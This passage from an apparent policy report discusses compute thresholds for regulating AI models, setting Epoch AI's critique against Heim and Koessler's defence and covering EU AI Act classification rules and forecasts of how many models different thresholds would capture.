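Giving a finished model tools can also make it more capable without further training. Epoch AI therefore suggests combining compute thresholds with benchmarks and expert testing, or regulating companies and applications instead of individual models.

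Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly on practical grounds, because developers can measure compute early and outsiders can verify it. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists, and the score depends on which tools the model has, how long it may work and how much effort the testers put in. A threshold based on test scores would therefore also depend on conventions, though different ones from those used to count FLOP.

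The two sides partly agree. Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter, and Epoch AI's essay acknowledges that compute can still be used to identify models that deserve scrutiny. European law already combines compute with evidence of capability to some extent, since a provider can use benchmark results to contest its classification and the Commission can designate a capable model that is below the compute threshold. The two sides still disagree about how much should depend on the compute figure.

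LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note in which reviewing the compute threshold is a priority for the year and the criteria for systemic risk are a lower priority. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would reduce the number of models above it by the end of 2028 from 165 to 81, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecasts. But if models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of compute, about as many new models would be close to the higher threshold each year as to the present one.

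A threshold could instead be defined relative to the largest training run. If it were always a tenth of that run, Kumar and Manning expect that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A counting convention that raised every total by the same percentage would have no effect, because it would also raise the threshold. But the effects of recomputation and attention on the total differ from model to model, so a common formula would still be necessary. Erben and colleagues point out that a relative threshold would also make it harder for developers to plan, because a competitor's training run could move it.
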